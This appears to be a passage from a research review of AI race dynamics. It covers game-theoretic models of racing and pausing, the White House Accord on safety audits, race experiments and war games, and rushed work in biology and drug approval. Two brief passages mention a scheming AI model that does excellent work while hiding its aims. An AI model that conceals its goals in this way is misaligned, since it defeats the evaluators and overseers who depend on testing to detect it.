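The model also assumes that each added precaution slows a team by the same amount and removes the same amount of risk. The first precautions may do far more good than the last. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can take only a fifth of the precautions needed for complete safety without falling behind. If that first fifth prevented half of all disasters, the risk would be 50 percent instead of 80. Another assumption is that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions. If the risk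 without precautions were only 15 percent, a lead of 0.2 would reduce it to 12 percent. The model is therefore much more useful for understanding what makes a race more or less dangerous than for predicting the chance of disaster.

In the model, a lower safety tax has the same effect as a longer lead. If complete safety takes five months of work instead of ten, a two-month lead covers 40 percent of that work instead of 20 percent. However, Stafford and colleagues warn that making a technology safer can tempt developers to use a more dangerous version of it, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

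Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally and is never worse than the worst defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse. In the paper's model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. Pausing removes the danger. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. Let *C* be the harm a catastrophe would do to a state, divided by what the state would gain from winning safely. The table uses the paper's formulas for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part.

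| Harm from a catastrophe (*C*) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races, even if the other pauses |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses, even if the other races |

So if a catastrophe is bad enough, pausing can be in a state's own interest. A lead affects each state differently. Suppose one state is ahead by slightly more than it would lose by pausing. It would pause by itself once *C* was above about 1.4, but its rival would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6. Between those values, the leader could end up pausing alone. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the risk of shared disaster can sustain restraint only when that risk is high.

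Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad for a country as winning would be good. By that reckoning, both states should pause. But a government that believes a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that its rival's victory would be almost as bad, may still race. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

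### When safer products sell better

Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. An agency that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

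The provider may still spend too little on safety because it can't collect in fees all the value its safety work creates for the agencies and their customers. Minimum safety standards would raise this spending in Tsoy's model, though very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller failures that more training data can reduce.

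For those failures, a company can sometimes improve safety without falling behind, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains why this doesn't extend to every danger. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace, and a company that postpones a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful one.

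Competition is therefore likely to lead developers to improve the kinds of safety that customers notice and neglect the kinds they don't. Customers will complain about a chatbot that invents refund policies. But a scheming model that did excellent work while hiding its aims would sell very well, and if its developer held it back for six months of tests, customers would see no benefit from the delay.

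## How much competition speeds development, and what common rules would change

The Armstrong model doesn't include time, so it can't show how many months of safety work are lost to competition. Two economic models from late 2026 track how the race unfolds over time. Gan calculates that a rule binding three racing companies would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to 69 months. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two rivals could slow down without such a rule. The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development and the heads of several other American AI companies said they agreed.

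### Three companies racing through takeoff

In Gan's model, each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the company chooses a share for capability research that it keeps throughout takeoff. A larger share shortens takeoff, but with diminishing returns. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 22, partly because the company's computing power doubles every six months regardless of the share it chooses.

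Going slowly is safer because a slow company knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. Each company produces a third of the total danger, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they survive, one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A company that arrives a year before its two rivals, which arrive together, has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

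Gan finds the research share at which none of the three companies would gain by changing its own share, and compares it with the single share that would be best for the three together.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
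| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt at first. But computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end this share is more than three times the research computing power the racing companies start with. Forethought's warning about Plan A applies here too. If the rule collapsed after five years, the companies would start racing again with far more chips.

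### Why each company hurries

Two forces make the companies go faster than they would if they decided together. First, a company that speeds up improves its own odds of winning the prize at its rivals' expense, even though someone wins it at any speed. Second, each company's extra speed endangers all three, but the company considers only the third of the loss that falls on itself. Gan calls the harm to the others the hazard externality.

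Gan measures both forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it:

reduction a racing company requires = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

reduction required under a common rule = *r*

Here *N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the cost of receiving profits a month later, which Gan sets at 0.0025. The contest sensitivity, *κ*, is 0.075 and measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds. The prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, *π*, is 0.5. With three companies:

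racing: 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

common rule: 0.0025

The total hazard is 1.39 when development runs at full speed. A racing company would accept a month's delay only if it removed about 6 percent of that hazard, while the three companies deciding together would accept a delay that removed 0.2 percent. Competition accounts for 0.075 of the reduction of about 0.08 that the racing company requires.

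It is harder to say how much of the risk comes from the contest, because the contest adds more risk when companies ignore part of the danger they create. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to anything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Moving from a race to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest alone would lower it by 63. But if each company first had to count all the danger its own research added, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then lower it by only 27 more points. Gan reports the results for both orders and their average, and repeats the calculation for a less dangerous takeoff.

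| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

If takeoff is less dangerous than the AI Futures Project fears, the harm that companies impose on one another explains more of the gap than the prize does. Reducing either the harm or the prize would help a great deal in the 75 percent case. Legal liability addresses the harm to others, though it has limits.

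### What one company can do alone

The companies in Gan's model start level, but the same formulas show what a company could do with a lead. In the table, one company uses its whole lead to slow down and finishes takeoff level with two rivals that keep spending 50 percent on research. The last column shows the risk if all three companies slowed down by the same amount.

| Months of delay | Research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three slow |
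|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 35% | 74% | 71% |
| 6 | 19% | 71% | 61% |
| 12 | 7.7% | 68% | 47% |
| 24 | 1.6% | 64% | 25% |

If one company used a two-year lead for safety work while its two rivals did not slow down, it would reduce the risk by only 11 percentage points, because the rivals produce two-thirds of that risk. A six-month delay that applied to all three companies would reduce it slightly more.

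Gan also models how the rivals would respond. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, because each now has a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, achieving 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. By Gan's formulas, the careful company would finish takeoff about four years after its rivals. A company that cuts its share only to 10 percent similarly achieves 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if everyone obeyed it.

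These figures are probably too pessimistic about a leader that shares what it learns. The model assumes that one company's safety knowledge doesn't protect the others, so it leaves out the main benefit Karnofsky expects from a lead: the leader finds cheap alignment methods and gives them away. The table covers only a lead that a company uses to make its own AI safe, so it also excludes Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the leader uses its advantage to get its rival to accept safety rules.

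A voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't last in this model. At the common-rule pace, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.0025, far less than the 0.0825 a company requires to wait when it decides for itself. Each company would therefore speed up again. A binding rule would delay all the companies equally and leave their order unchanged, but each company would gain by secretly breaking it, so someone would have to check compliance.

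### More companies

In Gan's main example, adding companies makes the race both faster and riskier. Two companies spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, take 28 months and face a 53 percent risk. Four or five companies spend 95 percent on research, which is everything left after safety, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent risk. This calculation assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at a given pace. If each new company adds its own danger instead, companies may do less research in response, but the total risk still rises with every company Gan adds, up to five.

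Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry's fixed pool of resources, such as chips, among more firms is dangerous. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market. They list mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments among the policies that could help in some circumstances. They also include having a cautious public developer join the race, so an extra competitor isn't always harmful.

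In Gan's model, going from three companies to two would reduce the risk almost as much as a common rule that added 12 months. Having only two companies would also leave fewer people in control of very powerful AI. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related complaint that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

### Publishing everything, or spending more on safety

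Gan finds one way to slow the companies to the common-rule pace without limiting their research, which is for every company to publish each capability finding immediately. This would remove both forces that speed them up. All the companies would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead. Each company's research would also move its rivals forward by the same amount, so the company would have to weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit.

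Aschenbrenner wants secrecy so that the leader has a long lead to use for safety work. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies slow down because publishing research makes a lead impossible. Actual publication falls well short of preventing leads, since companies keep some research private and even a short delay gives the publisher a head start. The model also leaves out foreign developers, who would read the findings too.

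Requiring more safety research reduces risk much less if companies can still race. In Gan's model, making every company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 percent would make takeoff much safer if the pace stayed the same. But racing companies would respond by taking computing power from customers and raising the share they use for AI development from 50 to 75 percent, so the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety budget and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. However, the companies in the model lose nothing by abandoning their customers. Real companies need the revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

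### How far the figures can be trusted

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75 percent risk, from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest must be if companies race this fast and how much slower they would go under a common rule, but it can't show that they do race this fast.

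For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes spending half their computing power on research the companies' best choice. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so hurrying through it also considerably reduces a company's exposure. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median takeoff of about a year falls inside this range. If Gan keeps the original contest strength instead, companies facing a 12-month takeoff spend 95 percent of their computing power on research and finish in nine months, while a common rule stretches the takeoff to 65 months. The rule still slows development, but the 95 percent figure contradicts the assumption that companies spend half. No contest strength fits that assumption when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, either. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though these aren't estimates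 for a full-speed takeoff.

The case for slowing down also depends on safety research working. If companies learned nothing from a month of it, slowing down would only expose them to risk for longer, and even a common rule would let them develop AI at full speed.

The companies in Gan's model can't change their research share over time. In the example, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. A company that could race early and slow down late, as Greenblatt and Larsen recommend, might therefore do better than these results suggest. The common rule is also the one that is best for the companies. It doesn't account for the interests of customers who would like better AI sooner, or of everyone else a catastrophe would hurt.

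### When two rivals can hold back by themselves

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold rises at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed as alignment research and institutions improve. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's capability rises.

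The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous a full-speed race would be:

both can hold back if effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

racing is no longer stable if effective hazard > (1 − *g*)*α*

The first line compares the danger with what the firms would gain if both went at full speed instead of the safe pace. The second compares it with what one firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is more because its rival doesn't slow down. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1.

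| Effective hazard | What the firms do from a level start at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They can't sustain the safe pace |
| 0.5 to 1 | They hold back if each expects the other to, and race otherwise |
| Above 1 | Holding back is stable and permanent racing isn't |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can make that happen alone. In the example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

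Restraint can last in this range because each firm knows that if it starts racing, its rival will too. This threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make restraint easier.

In the restrained outcome, the leading firm waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of the safety threshold. But if safety has fallen far behind capability, the wait would be long and itself dangerous, so the leader prefers to keep racing and protect its lead. Firms that want to hold back therefore have to start before capability gets too far ahead of safety.

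Both firms here care about disaster because slowing down makes it less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the risk of catastrophe does not restrain the players in its model. A catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting its rival do so. This reasoning fits a player who thinks the danger will be the same whatever it does, but it fits less well if a slower company is a safer one.

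### Why hidden progress makes cheating attractive

Companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while, so a rival may not notice at once that one of them has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before capabilities become visible. If the agreed pace is a fraction *g* of full speed and the delay is *L* months, a cheat's lead when its rival finds out is:

hidden lead = *L* × (1 − *g*)

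If two companies agreed to work at half speed and new models stayed secret for six months, a company that broke the agreement and worked at full speed would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone responded. That is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026, which was at most about two months. The company that cheated would keep this lead even if its rival then went at full speed too.

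In the middle range of danger, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay before a rival responds to cheating is short enough. With the numbers from the paper's example and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest delay that allows restraint is about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7. Above a hazard of 1, the firms can sustain restraint whatever the delay, because a firm wouldn't gain by cheating even if its rival never responded. But when progress is hidden, the firms can also end up racing however great the danger is, since neither gains by stopping alone.

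In the Armstrong model, sharing information usually made a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite for firms trying to keep to a slower pace, because a firm can respond to cheating only after seeing it. They suggest that firms commit to revealing their progress before release, perhaps through outside evaluators working inside the company, such as METR's. Their model has only two firms, though, and assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms spend on it.

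### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Internal controls monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator provides a separate check, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

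The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. It doesn't require them to publish audit results either, as Gan notes. It says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The US is therefore still relying on self-regulation, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start".

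It also had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

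The companies will hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from arriving early. Making the four layers compulsory would slow it only if they also limited research or let auditors hold back a model until the audit was finished.

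A limit on research could raise problems under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards may raise them. Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements about safety or the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but the model doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless.

### What audits could still achieve

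Audits could lower the risk by getting companies to do more or better safety work. Gan finds that the 25 percent safety budget cuts the risk from 75 to 54 percent if nothing limits speed, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra work might help. Audits might also make each month of safety research more productive, for example by finding faults sooner. If safety knowledge grew 25 percent faster, the risk would fall to 63 percent if companies kept their old pace. But racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, leaving the risk at 66 percent.

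The auditors could also make a later agreement on speed easier to keep. They will be able to see models that the public can't, and they could tell a regulator or the other companies how capable those models are. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, this would shorten the time in which a company could cheat undetected. Auditors who could also see how a company divided its computing power could check whether it was obeying a limit on research. The companies would have to agree to pass on this information, which the accord doesn't require.

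## How people behave in races: experiments, simulations and other fields

The model by Armstrong and colleagues and most models that build on it assume that developers work out which choice serves them best. Real people may be more careful or more reckless than that. Researchers have tested this with a paid experiment and role-playing games about AI. Records from biology and drug regulation also show how hurrying affects quality.

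### A race game played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps, which also earned more points immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

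Unsafe moves exposed a player to a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of moves that were unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how many points a player could expect if each player stuck to one kind of move throughout, whether or not both chose the same kind.

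| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, a player choosing between these two strategies does best by matching the rival. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe move would beat a rival who always played safe, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The player could expect about 99 points instead of 59.

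Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. From the second round on, these players chose the unsafe move 58 percent of the time.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how the player behaved in the race, but it didn't.

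Players facing a maximum risk of 10 percent were less careful, choosing the unsafe move 64 percent of the time. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group facing a maximum risk of 60 percent. The gap in unsafe moves was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for such differences between the groups' members and for the influence that paired players have on each other.

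### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In their fullest model, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002), which would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe move to about 65 percent.

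Even this result depends on the method. The registered version of the analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race, gave a coefficient of 0.282 that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players happening to meet each other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In the simplest models, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose the unsafe move, the opposite of the claim in the paper's title, but neither coefficient (0.106 and 0.065 per step) was significant at the usual level. The coefficient turned negative when the researchers let the effect of position depend on what both players had just done. It was −0.238 (*p* = 0.113), or −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) if the model also included the player's first move.

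Those negative figures apply only when both players made a safe move in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients in the fullest model gives the effect in the other cases.

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead on unsafe play |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | −0.296 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 |
| Both players unsafe | +0.205 |

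Players who had just been safe were more cautious when they were ahead, while players who had just been unsafe were less cautious when ahead. The paper gives no margins of error for these sums, so some of the effects may be zero. Players also get ahead by making unsafe moves, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits of the player who has one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these coefficients as cause and effect.

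Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader becoming more careful when it has time to spare, and this experiment only weakly supports that idea. It also can't show that competition made people reckless, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people who each played alone under the same risks.

The setback in this game was also quite unlike an AI catastrophe, because it hit only one player, and never the loser. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the favoured strategy in the researchers' calculations is to start safely and then copy the rival. Against a reckless opponent, a player who does this stays half a step behind and loses the race, but keeps a small, certain income. A company that came second would have no such protection if the winner's AI could kill everyone.

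### Role-played races

Role-playing games can include what the experiment left out, such as governments, spying, treaties and a disaster that affects everyone. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep either secret. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

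Many of the players knew the subject well. At least 39 of the games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. AI companies arranged four of the games for their own people, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

When all research was public, the companies "almost always" ended up in a race. Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, while putting most of their own research into capability. Near the end, they hurried to add the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

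Agreements to slow down were rare and often failed. When teams made one, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, as Katzke and Futerman fear. Nuclear weapons were used in a few games. The best results came when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict ways to check compliance.

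These stories are weak evidence about what real companies would do. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, and they decided what happened when players tried something the rules didn't cover. They drew the lessons largely from memory, with written records of only 17 of the 43 games. They report that things happened "often" or "in most games", without counts that others could check. They also compared notes for years, so their three accounts are not independent. They acknowledge most of these problems.

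The rules may have produced some of the results, too. The designers made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, so the games can't show that this would really happen. A team that waits on the last turn has no later chance to win, but a real company that postpones a release can still release the model the next month. Fernández Domingos and Han reduced this last-turn problem in their experiment by ending each race at random.

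It is still striking that no one delayed, because many players understood the danger and the facilitator reminded them that they could wait. But nothing real was at stake, and some may have kept going because they wanted to see how the story ended. The games are more useful for showing how a plan could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is. For instance, an AI company that expects its lead to last should consider how often players stole research from whoever was ahead.

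### Competition among biologists

Biology offers much better measurements, taken from races in which scientists' own careers were at stake. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when they collected their data and when they submitted the finished structure. The archive also scores every structure on objective measures, such as how sharp the data are and how well the structure fits them.

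Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 of these structures to test whether competition lowers quality. They couldn't directly observe how much competition each team expected, so they instead estimated how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure, using facts such as how many papers had already discussed the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with those at the 10th.

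The important structures were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to have teams racing to finish them. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the median to about the 24th percentile.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why the structures of important proteins tend to be lower quality. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each molecule, which predicts quality well, and the link between importance and low quality hardly changed. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive government funding to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about being first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. If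 difficulty were the whole explanation, the link would be just as strong in their work, but it was weaker.

Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields that randomly varied how much competition a project faced. Researchers who expected strong competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers agree with the records, although people don't always do what they say they will in a survey.

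So there is good evidence that competition lowers quality, but the size of the effect is less certain. The figure of 0.7 comes from comparing important proteins with unimportant ones, and competition may explain only part of the difference. The two-month figure is also uncertain, because the archive doesn't record how long a team spent growing its protein crystals, which can be the slowest step.

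These scientists rushed even though losing did them fairly little harm. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that a team beaten to publication was only 2.6 percent less likely to publish its own work. It was also nearly 20 percent less likely to get into a top journal, according to an article by iSchools, an association of information schools. The iSchools article also reports that 877 surveyed structural biologists significantly overestimated both the chance of losing a race and the harm from losing. In the Armstrong model's terms, their enmity was higher than the facts justified, and AI executives could make the same mistake.

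Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

People also hurry to meet deadlines when they have no rival. Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. A law passed that year let it charge drug companies fees and hire more staff, but required it to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. The limit was six months for drugs that patients urgently needed and 12 months, later cut to ten, for ordinary drugs.

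Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After a law set a six-month limit on reviews of urgent drugs, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

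They then followed 337 drugs from the years after the law to see which ones developed safety problems. Drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a black-box warning, the most serious kind of safety label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers ran out of time for the final discussions, in which they settle the wording of a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks.

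Doubtful drugs may also take longer to review, in which case more of them would reach the deadline however carefully the staff worked. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and its maker's experience. Their results held up, including in a further check that compared the drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before 1992.

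Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute these findings in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found clear errors in the data and argued that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both problems, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Safety withdrawals are rare, so misclassifying a few of the 337 drugs could change the result a great deal. The evidence that approvals pile up before deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that this caused harm.

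A later study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), found a similar pattern without relying on official deadlines. It showed that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. About 20 percent come in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8 percent if they were spread evenly across the year. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reports that drugs approved at the end of the year in the United States had twice as many harmful effects, including hospitalisations and deaths.

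Cohen, Gurun and Li think that regulators were trying to finish pending reviews before the holidays. There is no obvious reason for unusually dangerous drugs to be ready in December, so the calendar pattern is more convincing than a comparison based only on review deadlines. However, regulators might also leave their hardest cases until the end of the year. If Cohen, Gurun and Li are right, an AI company could rush its safety tests to meet a launch date it chose itself, even with a comfortable lead.

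### What carries over to AI companies

The FDA is more like an AI company than a pair of online players is. It is a large organisation with specialist staff, formal procedures and a legal duty to protect the public. Its reviewers had no competitor, yet they seem to have hurried as deadlines approached. A safety team and a written process may therefore not be enough to prevent rushed work if missing a deadline costs the organisation money.

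Investors could add to this pressure, and boards could resist it. Investors who expect a new model by a certain month are likely to object to a delay, much as Congress could cut the FDA's fees. The evidence from the structural-genomics groups suggests that people with the same training do more careful work when their income doesn't depend on being first. If so, a board committee should judge safety better when its members gain nothing from an early release, though it would also need the power to stop one. None of these studies tested such a committee.

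These findings are harder to apply to a danger that all the competitors share. Biologists who published a poor structure cost other scientists money, and regulators who approved a bad drug harmed patients, but neither group was risking its own survival. An AI executive who believed that a mistake could kill everyone might be far more careful, as in Roussel and colleagues' model when a catastrophe is bad enough. But because rivals create part of the danger too, the executive would gain less from caution, as in Gan's model. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because its players controlled their own risk and had only a few pounds to lose.

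Mistakes with AI may also be much harder to correct. Other laboratories can solve a protein's structure again, and regulators can withdraw a drug, but developers couldn't count on a second try with a scheming AI system.

None of this evidence compares people who had a long lead with people who had a short one. The biologists couldn't see how far ahead they were, and the regulators weren't racing anyone. In the experiment, a player could gain at most half a step on a rival in each round, so most leads were small and none lasted long. Judging by these studies, AI developers will probably cut some corners when they fear losing or face a deadline. Only the companies' own conduct can begin to show whether a company with months to spare would use them for safety.

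## What AI companies have done under time pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut back safety tests or safety promises while rivals were close, and both have also stopped some of their own work so that they could make it safer. Most of the known cutbacks happened between 2024 and early 2026, and most of the delays in the summer and autumn of 2026. The longest known halt to a large training run lasted roughly four to six weeks, so no company is yet known to have given up a lead of several months.

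### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had allowed six months for safety tests, and one tester said that it took two months to find some of the dangerous abilities. In May 2024 the safety team had about a week for the main tests of GPT-4o, according to the Washington Post. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

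In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its models, down from months, and that some had less than a week for the reasoning model o3. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said automated tests had made the work quicker.

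OpenAI allowed less time for testing as its lead shrank. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but by May 2024 Anthropic and Google had comparable models, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. This is the closest available comparison between a company with a long lead and the same company after losing it. It fits Aschenbrenner's view that a leader with time to spare will be more careful.

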